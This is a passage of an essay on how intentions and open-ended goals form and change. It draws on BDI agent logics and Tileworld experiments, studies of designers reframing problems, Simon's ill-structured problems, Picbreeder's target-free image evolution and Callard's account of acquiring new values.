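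A model needs separate parts for her aim, her beliefs about the task, and how reliably she does what she has decided to do in order to represent the four histories. The model must allow her aim to change over time and to be partly undecided, or it can't distinguish a change of mind from a goal that was still taking shape.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping these parts separate. In the tutorial experiment, describing a less optimistic scenario changed when students expected to finish but had no detectable effect on when they finished. If-then plans can change behaviour while the aim stays much the same. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) combined 12 comparisons in which researchers encouraged both groups to eat more fruit and vegetables, but only one group formed if-then plans. The planners reported eating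 0.29 more portions a day than the other group. This difference is small and self-reported, but it's hard to explain by a difference in the aims the researchers encouraged.

A student's beliefs about when she will finish can affect both what she intends and when she finishes. If she comes to believe that she cannot finish by 4 April, then on Bratman's account she can no longer rationally intend to. Buehler and colleagues suggest that an optimistic prediction may lead people to finish earlier than they otherwise would have, even if they miss the predicted date. A model that treated her forecast only as a report about the future would leave out these effects.

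An assistant that used such a model could fit its help to the reason each student is late. It might suggest a fixed writing time to the student who keeps getting distracted, and tell the one with the slow analysis how long other people's analyses took. Neither would help the student who has chosen to run another experiment, and reminders about 4 April would irritate her. If she has not decided what the thesis should contain, she probably needs to talk to her supervisor more than she needs a schedule.

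A model with this much freedom might be able to explain anything. If a student has not opened her thesis since January, the model could still attribute to her a strong desire to finish and explain her inactivity as poor execution. Adding parts to the model is therefore worthwhile only if the program also has evidence besides the outcome. Drafts and calendars would show whether she worked when she had planned to, and how long each step took. If she turned down a holiday in March, that would be some evidence that she was then committed to the April date. Programs that infer goals from failed plans depend on this kind of evidence, because they work from the steps a person took before the plan failed.

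## Software agents built to form and keep intentions

The designer of an artificial agent has to decide beforehand which reasons should make it change course and how often it should stop to look for them, whereas a student can judge for herself whether running a second experiment is a good enough reason to postpone her thesis. Since the 1980s, researchers have worked on these design questions with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that put Bratman's theory of partial plans into software.

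A software agent's beliefs are the data it stores about its surroundings, its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has selected and is working on. A programmer can use these names without thinking that the agent believes or wants anything as a person does.

### A cycle of deliberating and acting

Suppose the assistant planning the birthday dinner is a BDI agent, and the restaurant cancels. The agent first updates its beliefs to remove the Saturday booking. It then generates options, such as booking somewhere else, moving the dinner to Sunday or hiring a cook. Next, it compares these options with its current intentions. It already intends to hold the dinner on Saturday, so it discards the Sunday option without evaluating it. It deliberates only about the remaining options and might choose another restaurant.

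To act on this choice, the agent looks in a library of plans written by a programmer. Each plan specifies which goal it serves, when it applies and what steps it contains. One plan for booking a table might apply to restaurants with a website, and another to those that take bookings only by phone. A step can itself be a goal, such as paying a deposit, and the agent chooses a plan for that goal only when it reaches that step. After one or more steps, the agent checks for new information, decides whether to carry on or reconsider the choice of restaurant, and repeats the cycle.

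An early example was IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), which Bratman, Israel and Pollack outlined in 1988. Its most distinctive part was the filter, which discards options that conflict with existing plans, such as Sunday. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that such an option can still get through if it looks important enough to trigger an override, which the designer defines in advance. A slightly cheaper table on Sunday would not trigger it, but news that the mother is away on Saturday should. The agent spends its time deliberating if the override is triggered too easily, and misses things that matter if it is hardly ever triggered.

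Options can also conflict with an agent's beliefs, which is harder to handle. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, explain that on Bratman's view such an option is still admissible if adopting it would change the belief. For example, suppose a woman believes she will be at home all evening only because she has no other plans. She can still accept an invitation to go out, because accepting would change that belief. Accepting would not change her belief that the last train leaves at ten, so she has to plan around the train.

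The best-known early BDI program was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI International. Researchers used it to control a mobile robot and to diagnose faults in the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, the small jets that turn the craft in orbit. The shuttle already had written procedures for malfunctions, which suited a plan library. PRS could start a procedure, choose the details as readings came in, and put it aside if a more serious fault appeared.

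Like the photocopier's help system, PRS relied on plans its designers had written. But the plans were for its own actions, so it did not have to guess what anyone else was trying to do. Its plans were partial and could be revised, although people had already decided what counted as a fault and what a repair should achieve.

### A definition of commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly what it is for an agent to be committed to a goal, by specifying when the agent can drop it. Meyer and colleagues reproduce the definition in three steps. Slightly simplified, it reads:

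AGoal *p* = Pref(F *p*) ∧ Bel(¬*p*)

PGoal *p* = AGoal *p* ∧ [AGoal *p* U (Bel *p* ∨ Bel(G ¬*p*) ∨ *q*)]

Intend *p* = PGoal *p* ∧ Bel(F ∃*a* Happ(*a*, *p*))

Here *p* is the outcome, such as "there is a table for Saturday". F means "at some time from now on", G means "at all times from now on" and U means "until". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Bel *p* means that the agent believes *p*. The logic represents an agent's beliefs as the set of all courses of events that fit them. The agent selects some of these, and Pref *p* means that *p* is true in every one it selects.

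The first line defines an achievement goal. The agent has selected futures in which it gets a table at some point, and believes it does not have one yet. The second line makes the goal persistent. The agent keeps it until it believes it has a table or believes it never will, or until *q* becomes true. Here *q* means that the agent has lost its reason for wanting the table, for instance because the man has called off the dinner. The third line adds that the agent believes it will do something (*a*) that brings about the outcome.

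*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) sets out Cohen and Levesque's full version of the third line, which is stricter. The agent must be committed to bringing about the outcome right after believing that it was about to do so. This rules out lucky accidents. If a man intends to wake his flatmate but wakes her by accidentally dropping a pan, he has not carried out his intention.

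Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that the definition builds intention out of belief, preference, time and action, since Bratman had argued that intention is a separate state. But the definition still distinguishes an intention from a strong desire. In the earlier example, two people find lunch and dinner equally attractive, and only one has decided on dinner. Under the definition, only that person intends to have dinner, because only that person has selected futures that contain dinner and will go on selecting them.

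At about the same time, Anand Rao and Georgeff developed a rival logic in which belief, goal and intention are all basic. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) describes an agent as "fanatically" committed if it gives up a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. This is Cohen and Levesque's definition without *q*; with *q*, the commitment is "relativized". Rao and Georgeff also considered a rule that an agent always performs the basic actions it intends. Meyer and colleagues think this rule is too strict because an agent may reasonably delay an action.

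### Little Nell and the dentist

In 1982, the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a story that shows how easily a sensible-looking rule for dropping intentions can fail. Little Nell is tied to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley plans to rescue her and is confident that the plan will work, so he now believes that she will be safe. But he follows the rule that he should drop an intention when he believes its goal will come about, since there is then nothing left to do. He therefore drops the plan, which puts Nell in danger again, so he makes the plan again. He may repeat this cycle until the train arrives.

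Cohen and Levesque's definition avoids the loop because the intention ends when the agent believes that Nell is safe, but not when it believes that she *will* be safe.

Dudley's rule was partly right, however. If a signalman has already diverted the train, Dudley can go home, even though he has neither rescued Nell nor found her rescue impossible. Meyer and colleagues give a similar case of a student who has forgotten his key and plans to climb the dormitory wall, until another student opens the door. In both cases, it seems the agent should drop its plan if the goal would come about even if the agent did nothing. To apply this condition, the agent has to imagine a future without its own plan, which Dudley failed to do. The definition has no separate clause for this condition, so a programmer has to write it into *q*.

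Another problem is how to keep the logic from implying that people intend everything they expect to follow from their intentions. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who chooses a filling and believes that every filling hurts selects only futures that contain pain. She does not intend the pain, however, because intention also requires persistence. If the dentist offers an injection, she will accept it and select futures without pain, even though she has not been in pain yet and could still choose to be. She was therefore never committed to the pain. The same test distinguishes Anscombe's two men pumping poisoned water. If the water turned out to be clean, the poisoner would look for more poison, while the man who was only doing his job would go on pumping.

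Creel and colleagues note that the solution leaves a small part of the problem unsolved, and that the logic also treats agents as believing every logical consequence of their beliefs. Meyer and colleagues describe a different logic that guarantees that agents do not intend side effects, but it oddly allows an agent to prefer a dinner that is cheap and nearby without preferring a cheap one.

### When to give up

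Munindar Singh thought that Cohen and Levesque had made intentions too hard to drop. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), he gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe has not reached Mars, he could still get there, and he still has his reason for going, which was to be in the history books. Cohen and Levesque's definition therefore seems to require him to carry on.

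The definition leaves *q* unspecified, so *q* could be "Joe cannot stand the training", but only if someone thinks of the training beforehand. If *q* is instead "anything that changes Joe's mind", the definition fits every case, and a programmer can no longer use it to determine when the agent should stop. Meyer and colleagues leave *q* out of their main version partly because it is hard to say anything general about it.

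Singh also considers letting an agent drop an intention when it becomes too demanding, or when the outcome would come about without any demanding action. This would release Joe from his intention and let Dudley go home when the train is diverted. But Singh argues that this rule makes intentions redundant, because the agent keeps an intention exactly as long as it is worthwhile. If the agent must work that out at every moment, it loses the main benefit of commitment, which is to save deliberation.

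He proposes giving each intention a level of commitment equal to the benefit the agent expects when it adopts the intention. The agent then reconsiders only after putting in much more effort than this level, or after trying all the easy and safe means it knows. Someone who has to be at the airport by six might hail several taxis, walk to a busier street and telephone a friend, but should not hijack a bus. This is a sensible way to limit effort, but people also give up intentions for reasons unrelated to effort. If Joe becomes a father and no longer wants to leave the Earth, he has not made any extra effort, so he would not reconsider under this rule.

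In 1992, Singh identified further problems, which Creel and colleagues try to repair. One is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Intending an action means having the goal of having just done it, and an agent that has just rung an alarm already believes it has done that. Creel and colleagues therefore tie each action to an expected result, so a lumberjack's second stroke can be intentional because he expects it to cut deeper than the first.

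Another problem is that an agent with two intentions has to know in advance how it will interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to achieve something without necessarily knowing how, while a strong one includes a plan that the agent believes it is carrying out now. The man planning the dinner could weakly intend both to feed his guests and to finish his tax return, and work out the order as he goes.

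Singh's remaining objection is that the theory allows an agent's goals to come true without the agent doing anything about them. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put things off forever. This assumption rules out the unwanted result but does not explain how an agent comes to act.

In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin criticise the notion of an achievement goal. Meyer and colleagues explain the criticism with a general who sends a message and believes he will never learn whether it arrived. On the original definition, he can still have its arrival as a goal. Herzig and Longin require his goal to be that he will *believe* the message has arrived. This helps him know when to stop pursuing the goal, but it also changes what he wants. A forged reply could give him that belief, and a general who cares about his message would not want this.

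Sadek and Bretier changed the link between an agent's actions and its goals, pointing out that an agent can intend an outcome that someone else will complete, as when an assistant asks a restaurant to reserve a table. This seems right for any agent that works with people. They also considered a stronger definition, in which an agent is committed to every means that it believes would work. Meyer and colleagues observe that, under this definition, someone who intends to spend the weekend in Paris could be committed to stealing a car during a train strike.

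Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, concluded that there was still no agreed logic of intention, that few logics dealt with revising intentions, and that the logics and the working programs had developed separately and contributed little to each other. For example, PRS filled in its plans as it went along, but Cohen and Levesque's logic has no account of how "go to Paris in the spring" becomes "take the seven o'clock train". Herzig, Perrussel and colleagues (2016), in *Refinement of intentions*, addressed this gap by treating a high-level intention as an action that the agent cannot yet perform and must keep breaking down until it reaches steps it can perform.

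### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

A rule for when an agent should drop an intention leaves open how often the agent should check it. This partly answers Singh's worry about constant deliberation, because an agent could have a demanding rule but apply it only occasionally. How often it should check depends on how fast its surroundings change and how long it takes to deliberate, so researchers turned to experiments.

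*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for this purpose. A robot moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how quickly objects come and go and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting. Pollack calls Tileworld "highly artificial". This is deliberate, because it would be hard to change one thing at a time in a real environment.

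Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version in which an agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total it could have scored. A bold agent reconsidered its choice of hole only after finishing its plan, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

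Both agents became less effective as the world changed faster. The bold agent did better when change was slow, because the cautious one kept stopping to confirm a choice that was still good. The cautious agent could do better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, since it detected when its hole had gone or a better one had opened nearby. When Kinny and Georgeff made planning slower, the advantage shifted towards the bold agent. They also found that a bold agent improved if it replanned whenever its target disappeared, which amounts to dropping an intention on learning that it is impossible.

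Pollack later replicated and extended these experiments in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, could build stockpiles and scored more for matching a tile's shape to a hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one rarely reconsidered before finishing a plan.

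The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at the nine intermediate rates but not at the slowest or the fastest. In the slowest world either agent could sometimes complete everything, and in the fastest both failed at nearly everything. Pollack attributes the pattern to two losses that grow as the world speeds up: time lost to deliberating and opportunities lost by ignoring new options. The value of commitment rises and then falls, but in her experiments it never became negative. Kinny and Georgeff, by contrast, found that a cautious agent could do better in a fast world, perhaps because deliberation took up more time in the richer version.

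These results support Bratman's argument that an agent with limited time can do better by not reconsidering every decision. They give less support to the rest of his theory. The robot had no one to coordinate with, so the experiments did not test whether commitment helps people to rely on each other. The experimenters also decided how many points everything was worth, so the robot never had to work out what was worth doing. When it reconsidered, it only compared how many points each option would now earn.

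### Adding a language model

A language model could replace some of the hand-written parts of a BDI agent. Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that language models can interpret goals in ordinary words, without a programmer first defining each domain's vocabulary. They can also write and revise plans. An assistant with such a model would not need a library entry for restaurants that only take calls, and it might suggest options, such as a picnic, that no programmer had considered.

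Ferreira nevertheless argues that most language-model agents lack something the BDI tradition tried to provide. They usually start when a user gives them a task or a scheduled event occurs, and stop when the task is over. An assistant that accompanies someone all day also needs standing commitments, and has to judge when to act on them. In Ferreira's example, the assistant receives a critical warning about a system at the user's work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Normally the warning should come first, but if one of the messages said that the user's child was on the way to hospital, that would come first and a colleague could deal with the warning.

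This is close to the problem of IRMA's override, but IRMA's designer had to define in advance what was important enough to get through. Ferreira instead wants the agent to assess the whole situation, including its commitments, the user's probable condition and what the user has authorised, and to be able to wait or ask as well as act. This reasonably describes what a good assistant would do, but the work is theoretical, with no experiments, so it does not show that a language model can make these judgements reliably.

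One way to combine the two approaches would be to have the language model keep a written record of each intention, which ordinary software then checks. For the birthday dinner, such a record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | A table for Saturday evening |
| Priority | Above the week's other errands |
| Persistence | Keep trying until Friday noon, and ignore small differences in price |
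| Termination | Stop if a restaurant confirms, if none has room, or if the son calls off the dinner |

Most of this is familiar from the older work. The target is Cohen and Levesque's *p*, and the conditions for termination are their three ways of dropping a goal. The priority partly serves the purpose of Singh's level of commitment, and the entry for persistence specifies when the agent should not reconsider. The new part is that a language model could fill in the record from the man's message, proposing conditions such as "if the son calls off the dinner" even though no programmer had written a rule about sons or dinners.

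Such a record would also make some mistakes easier to find, because the man could read it and object that his mother would rather eat on Sunday than go to a bad restaurant. But the software would enforce whatever the model had written, so if the model had marked Saturday as fixed without being told, the agent would hold to that as firmly as to something the man had said.

BDI programs have carried out and revised partial plans since the 1980s, so a program doesn't need a complete list of steps to follow. In the usual design, however, a programmer supplies the goals the agent can choose from and the conditions under which it drops them. Even when a language model does some of that work, the agent's plans mainly leave open how to achieve a goal. In Cohen and Levesque's definition, *p*, which the agent intends to achieve, is a definite condition that stays the same as long as the agent has the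 intention.

Some later theories do let an agent change a detail of an existing intention, such as which car to rent for a trip. That would cover the man if he moved his dinner to another restaurant, but not obviously if he set out to give a family meal and, while looking at rooms, began to want a party for everyone his mother had ever worked with. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, he would have dropped one intention and adopted another, and the definition would not explain how his work on the first led him to the second.

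## Designers who changed the problem while solving it

Professional designers often change what they are trying to achieve while they work, much as the man looking at rooms for a family meal began to want a party. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) studied nine industrial designers who worked alone on the same assignment. Each had two and a half hours to propose a "litter disposal system" for a new Dutch train. All nine worked in design consultancies and had five to twenty years of experience.

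The designers thought aloud, and the experimenter reminded them to do so only if they had been silent for more than 30 seconds. Two video cameras recorded them and their sketches. The experimenter had prepared information sheets on subjects such as materials, the client and a survey of passengers, but handed one over only when a designer asked about its subject. The recordings therefore show when each designer began to think that something mattered, which the designers might misremember afterwards. However, the method captures only the thoughts they put into words.

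### From a litter bin to a train toilet

Designer 3 had been working for 26 minutes when he thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. He asked whether this was outside the assignment, and said that he liked to manipulate assignments because they were often too narrow. He then realised that trains already had another system for getting rid of waste, the toilets, and asked for information about them. He was shocked to learn that they were also just holes that opened onto the rails. He found this ugly and backward, so he adopted the new goal of changing the toilets too. He started designing a container that would suck in and compress litter, and after some sketching he asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway company.

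The hole in the floor was useful even though the designer moved on from it, because it led him to ask about the toilets, and the answer gave him a new goal. He remained committed to dealing with the litter throughout. Bratman's theory of partial plans allows for this kind of persistence, but the designer was changing what would count as a good result as well as filling in the means. He seems to have recognised that the client might not agree with the change.

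Designer 4 first enlarged his task and then reduced it. In the 20th minute he noticed that the brief referred to a system, so he decided he also had to work out how the litter would leave the train. Later he kept the existing method of emptying the bins, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time.

One change that all nine designers made to the problem was to decide that the train should collect newspapers separately. The information sheets mentioned that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers left them on luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway company was thinking about recycling. Each designer found most of these facts and drew the same conclusion from them. They were all enthusiastic about the idea and thought it was original, but 21 students had also had it in an earlier study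 with the same assignment. A new aim can apparently feel original to a designer and still be predictable from the information the designer has seen.

Once the designers had the idea, they redefined the problem, checked whether the new version suited their earlier ideas, and modified their designs. Some added a newspaper holder to the bin, while one put a rack on the end wall of each compartment. Dorst and Cross call this process "co-evolution", a term from a model by Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. In this model, a designer's understanding of the problem and their ideas for solving it keep changing each other until the two match.

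Dorst and Cross describe selected episodes but do not count how often designers redefined the assignment. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of a design team, found that such episodes occurred regularly and that the team leader often started them.

It is less clear that changing the problem produces better designs. Five design teachers graded the nine concepts out of ten. Designer 3 received the highest average for creativity (7.6) and designer 4 the highest overall (7.0). Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, sorted the same designers by strategy and reported that those who concentrated on generating solutions, including designer 3, tended to score higher for creativity but lower overall. This group had only three members, though, and one received the lowest creativity score of the nine.

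Kruger and Cross also classified the designers' remarks. Nearly a fifth of designer 3's remarks identified constraints and requirements, but the share that defined the problem rounds to zero. This fits the impression that he changed the problem by proposing solutions and finding out what they involved.

### Problems that nobody can state in advance

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber had already given a general argument for expecting this. Their 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as deciding where to put a freeway. By "wicked" they meant something like tricky or malignant, not immoral.

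Their main claim is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information needed to understand it depends on one's ideas for solving it. Suppose a planner wants to reduce poverty. If she thinks people are poor because they lack skills, she needs to know about schools, but if she suspects the cause is ill health, she needs to know about clinics. To write down everything relevant at the beginning, she would first have to think of every possible solution. Similarly, designer 3 had no reason to ask about toilets until he thought of making a hole in the floor.

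Rittel and Webber go further and say that formulating the problem and conceiving a solution are the same process. This seems too strong, because city officials might establish that residents lack skills and still have no idea how to teach them. Rittel and Webber could reply that "teach them skills" is already a rough solution, but working out the details may be most of the work. Their argument requires only the weaker claim that people learn what to ask by considering possible answers.

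Several other properties of wicked problems concern goals. There is no rule for when to stop, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, as designer 4 did with his seat. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no test of them is final because their consequences continue indefinitely. No one can list all the possible solutions. Rittel and Webber's suggestions for street crime include disarming the police, repealing laws and giving free loot to would-be thieves.

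People call a goal "open-ended" either because nobody can list the candidates for it beforehand or because its pursuit has no fixed end. Wicked problems can be open-ended in both senses. But Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, which is difficult partly because people want different things. Residents and motorists may disagree about a freeway even though each knows exactly what they want. Their disagreement would prevent a planner from writing a specification that everyone accepted, but it would not be evidence that any individual's goal was indeterminate.

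Rittel and Webber apply their argument to mathematical optimisation, which requires a set of permitted solutions and a measure of performance. They say choosing these is the wicked part, and probably more essential than the calculation that follows. Their argument is a good reason not to start with a fixed specification, but it doesn't settle whether a program could help to revise one.

### Simon's architect

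In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) reached a more optimistic conclusion than Rittel and Webber had in the same year. He was continuing a discussion started by Walter Reitman and did not mention them, but his argument works as a reply. Simon agreed that many problems have no definite test of success at the outset, but he denied that computers would need a new kind of process to solve them. He and Vera argued much the same twenty years later in their reply to Suchman.

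Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client has told the architect roughly how many rooms she needs and how much she can spend, which Simon expects the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2. These details aren't enough to test whether a design is right. The architect also has no complete list of possible designs, since it would have to include geodesic domes and houses made of ice or camel hide.

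The task nevertheless reminds him of decisions he has to make, such as the style and the number of storeys. He divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, which consists of supports, a roof, an outer covering and utilities, including plumbing, heating and electricity. When he reaches the heating, he remembers that it should keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit even when it is five below zero outside, and he thinks of various fuels and ways of distributing the heat. This part of the problem is now well structured because he has a definite test and a manageable number of options. The design as a whole remains ill structured because he does not yet know what requirements he will remember when he gets to the windows.

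Simon proposes that a program could work in the same way if it had two parts:

- A problem solver works on the current task. It could resemble the General Problem Solver, an early program that needed a goal and a set of permitted operations before it could start.
- A retrieval mechanism recognises features of the current design and finds related information in a large memory. It can interrupt the problem solver to add a constraint, a smaller goal or a new option.

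The problem solver therefore always has a definite problem, but the problem keeps changing. Simon argues that gathering all the relevant information at the beginning would achieve little, because the problem solver can use only a small amount at once and would still have to find the right items when it needed them.

Simon acknowledges that an architect working this way might undo an earlier decision without noticing, and might never think of some requirements he would have accepted. The order of work also matters, since an architect who starts with the facade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

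Organisations can prevent some of these mistakes. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval constructors consulted specialists in areas such as engines, guns and torpedoes, who each contributed requirements. About fourteen departments took part and settled conflicts at conferences.

Information can also come from outside. A robot has only a simplified description of its surroundings, so it will keep finding things it did not expect. Simon says it can use them as the architect uses his memories, by revising its description of the problem and carrying on. On this account, the information about the toilets gave designer 3 a new problem, which he could work on in the ordinary way.

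### Retrieving a criterion or acquiring one

Simon says that all the information needed to define the problem is potentially available, but spread throughout memory. If so, the architect's requirements resemble the nut allergy that the man planning his mother's birthday dinner forgot to mention, more than the guest list he had not decided on. This explains the heating well, because the architect learned about indoor temperatures long ago and Simon explains when that knowledge is applied.

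Designer 3 is a harder case. He learned that the toilets opened onto the rails, but this would not have given him a new goal unless he also minded. The explanation most favourable to Simon is that the designer already disapproved of dumping waste but had not applied this standard to trains. His immediate shock fits that explanation. Similarly, the designers could derive "keep newspapers separate" from what they had read and from ordinary aims such as making the cleaners' work easier, without already having it in memory. A program could derive new criteria in this way too, so Simon's approach can explain some criteria that nobody had stored.

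Simon's account explains less when existing standards conflict. According to Murray, the navy's conferences chose the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", which assumes that the participants could already judge how much each feature was worth. An architect's client may never have considered how much daylight she would give up for a quieter bedroom, and might decide only when she sees a model of the house. Simon's program could add her decision to its constraints and continue, but his account does not explain how she reached it.

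In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) gives a larger role to goals that emerge during the work. In a chapter on social planning, he compares long-term design to oil painting, where each new patch of colour changes the pattern on the canvas and the painter finds new aims in the changed pattern. He thinks cities can develop similarly, because people discover new goals by acting on their present ones. On this view, what planners call final goals are criteria for choosing the conditions they will leave to their successors. Simon even suggests that people could search without a target, guided only by what seems new or interesting.

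This account explains more about where new goals come from, since the unfinished painting prompts them. But two painters could look at the same canvas and want to do different things with it, and Simon does not explain why. His suggestion about searching without a target is easier to test, because a computer can generate options and people can choose whichever ones interest them.

### Breeding pictures with and without a target

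In 2007, researchers at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder, a website where users evolve images. A user selects the images she likes from a set, and the program produces a new generation of variations on them (Secretan, Beato et al., *Picbreeder*, 2011). She repeats this until she is satisfied, then publishes the result, which other users can develop further.

Each image comes from a network of mathematical functions that takes the position of a point and returns its brightness. The program varies the network and gradually adds to it, so later images can be more complex. By August 2010, the site had more than 7,500 published images. On average, a published image took 151 generations, including those from earlier users. One lineage led to a skull after 74 generations. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and according to Woolley and Stanley,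 users chose them for their own appeal.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same kind of search could find such images again if they were fixed targets. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the human choosers with a measure of similarity. For each feature, such as the brightness of a point, the program compared the candidate's value *c* with the target's value *t*:

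difference = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

The difference is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the two values move apart. The program averaged the differences to get an error and gave the image a score of 1 − error². A run succeeded if an image scored more than 0.75.

Woolley and Stanley ran the search 20 times for each of six targets. Each generation contained 150 images, compared with 15 on Picbreeder, and a run could last 30,000 generations.

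| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations originally needed on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | 74 |

The eye shows what went wrong. For about the first seven generations of its original development, its ancestors looked nothing like an eye. A program that rewards resemblance will discard such images, even though they contain structures that later prove useful. It makes small corrections to one part of the image after another, which produces needlessly complicated networks. The successful copies of the crescent used about 20 functions on average, compared with seven in the original.

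The similarity measure did work on an easier task. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern, and the program had to find only the strengths of five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The comparison still favours Picbreeder, because its users could publish anything they liked and the researchers chose the targets, including the skull, afterwards. Similarly, someone usually wins a lottery, but a person named in advance almost certainly won't. Woolley and Stanley accept that the system found the skull once and has shown no tendency to find it again, but argue that its real achievement is to produce interesting images regularly. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment does not show that wandering is a good way to reach a particular image. It does show that resemblance to a finished product can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there.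 Similarly, a designer who considered only improved litter bins would have missed the question about the toilets.

### Whether the choosers had a target after all

A critic could say that Picbreeder's users had unstated standards all along. People like symmetry and readily see faces in patterns, so the search may have had an objective in the users' heads rather than in the software.

Woolley and Stanley respond that people who come to the site wanting a specific image often find it frustrating, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. This is a good answer to the suggestion that users knew how to reach the skull, but they could still have had general standards, and Secretan and colleagues' figures suggest that they shared some. The ten most frequent labels users gave their images included "Face", "Eye" and "Creature". Highly rated images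 also had an average of 0.37 highly rated direct descendants, compared with 0.09 for all images.

The critic is therefore probably right that tacit standards guided the search, but these were not targets in the sense that Woolley and Stanley tested. A woman who likes faces can recognise an appealing one without having had that face in mind. It is harder to say whether her taste stayed the same while she was choosing. The figures show what users selected but not why, and a lineage that passed between several users may have had no constant standard even if each user had one.

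If someone could write down a user's taste as a rule, a program could apply it without her. The experiment does not rule this out, because it tested only rules that rewarded resemblance to a target. It also replaced human vision with a comparison of points, so some of the failures may have come from that crude comparison rather than from having a target. Researchers could test both possibilities by asking people to select images that resemble a given skull, and by having a program select images using a general measure of interest.

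Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, did something close to the second of these in another setting. Their method, novelty search, has no human chooser and rewards behaviour that differs from what the program has already tried. Woolley and Stanley report that it solved some misleading mazes more often and more quickly than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. Searching without a target therefore does not always depend on unstated human taste. The researchers still had to define a solved maze, and they fixed the novelty rule in advance, although it does not describe the exit.

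A Picbreeder user publishes an image because she is satisfied with it, so a program choosing images for her could not decide when to stop from novelty alone. It would have to learn her taste from her selections and allow for that taste changing as she saw more images, just as people's criteria can change while they grade a language model's answers.

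## Wanting something one cannot yet value

A Picbreeder user can tell which images she likes, but other people set out to acquire a liking they know they lack. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Agnes Callard (2016) discusses the project of coming to appreciate classical music. Suppose symphonies mostly bore a student, but she suspects she is missing something, so she enrols in a music appreciation class.

The student's goal is indeterminate because it leaves unsettled some questions that matter to her and that she cannot yet answer. She can say that she wants to appreciate classical music, but not what that would involve. It might involve following the structure of a fugue, being moved by a singer, or something she has never heard of. If an interviewer pressed her to choose, she would have to rely on the taste she is trying to improve. The man planning his mother's birthday could settle the guest list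 by thinking about people he already knew, but the student has to listen to a lot of music first.

### Acting on an incomplete reason

The student wants to value music for itself, not only to get something she already wants, such as a good grade. If the grade were her only aim and she could get it by memorising a summary, she would have no reason to listen. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, uses the term "self-cultivation" for acquiring skills or desires that serve one's existing values. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a hostile review of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), gives Callard's example of a man who joins a gym hoping to come to love exercise, but only for the sake of his health.

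Perhaps the student takes the music class because she already wants to become a music lover. Callard replies that someone in her position can't judge the value of having a preference any better than the value of its object. She can't yet see what is good about music, so she can't see what is good about loving it either.

The student's later self may see this clearly, but the student does not yet have that self's reasons. Later approval is also an unreliable guide, as two cases in Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) show. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to swap it for the healthy one she could have had by waiting three months. That love hardly seems a good reason not to wait. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing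 it would raise her literary standards, so she would wish she had not bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew reports a related worry from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

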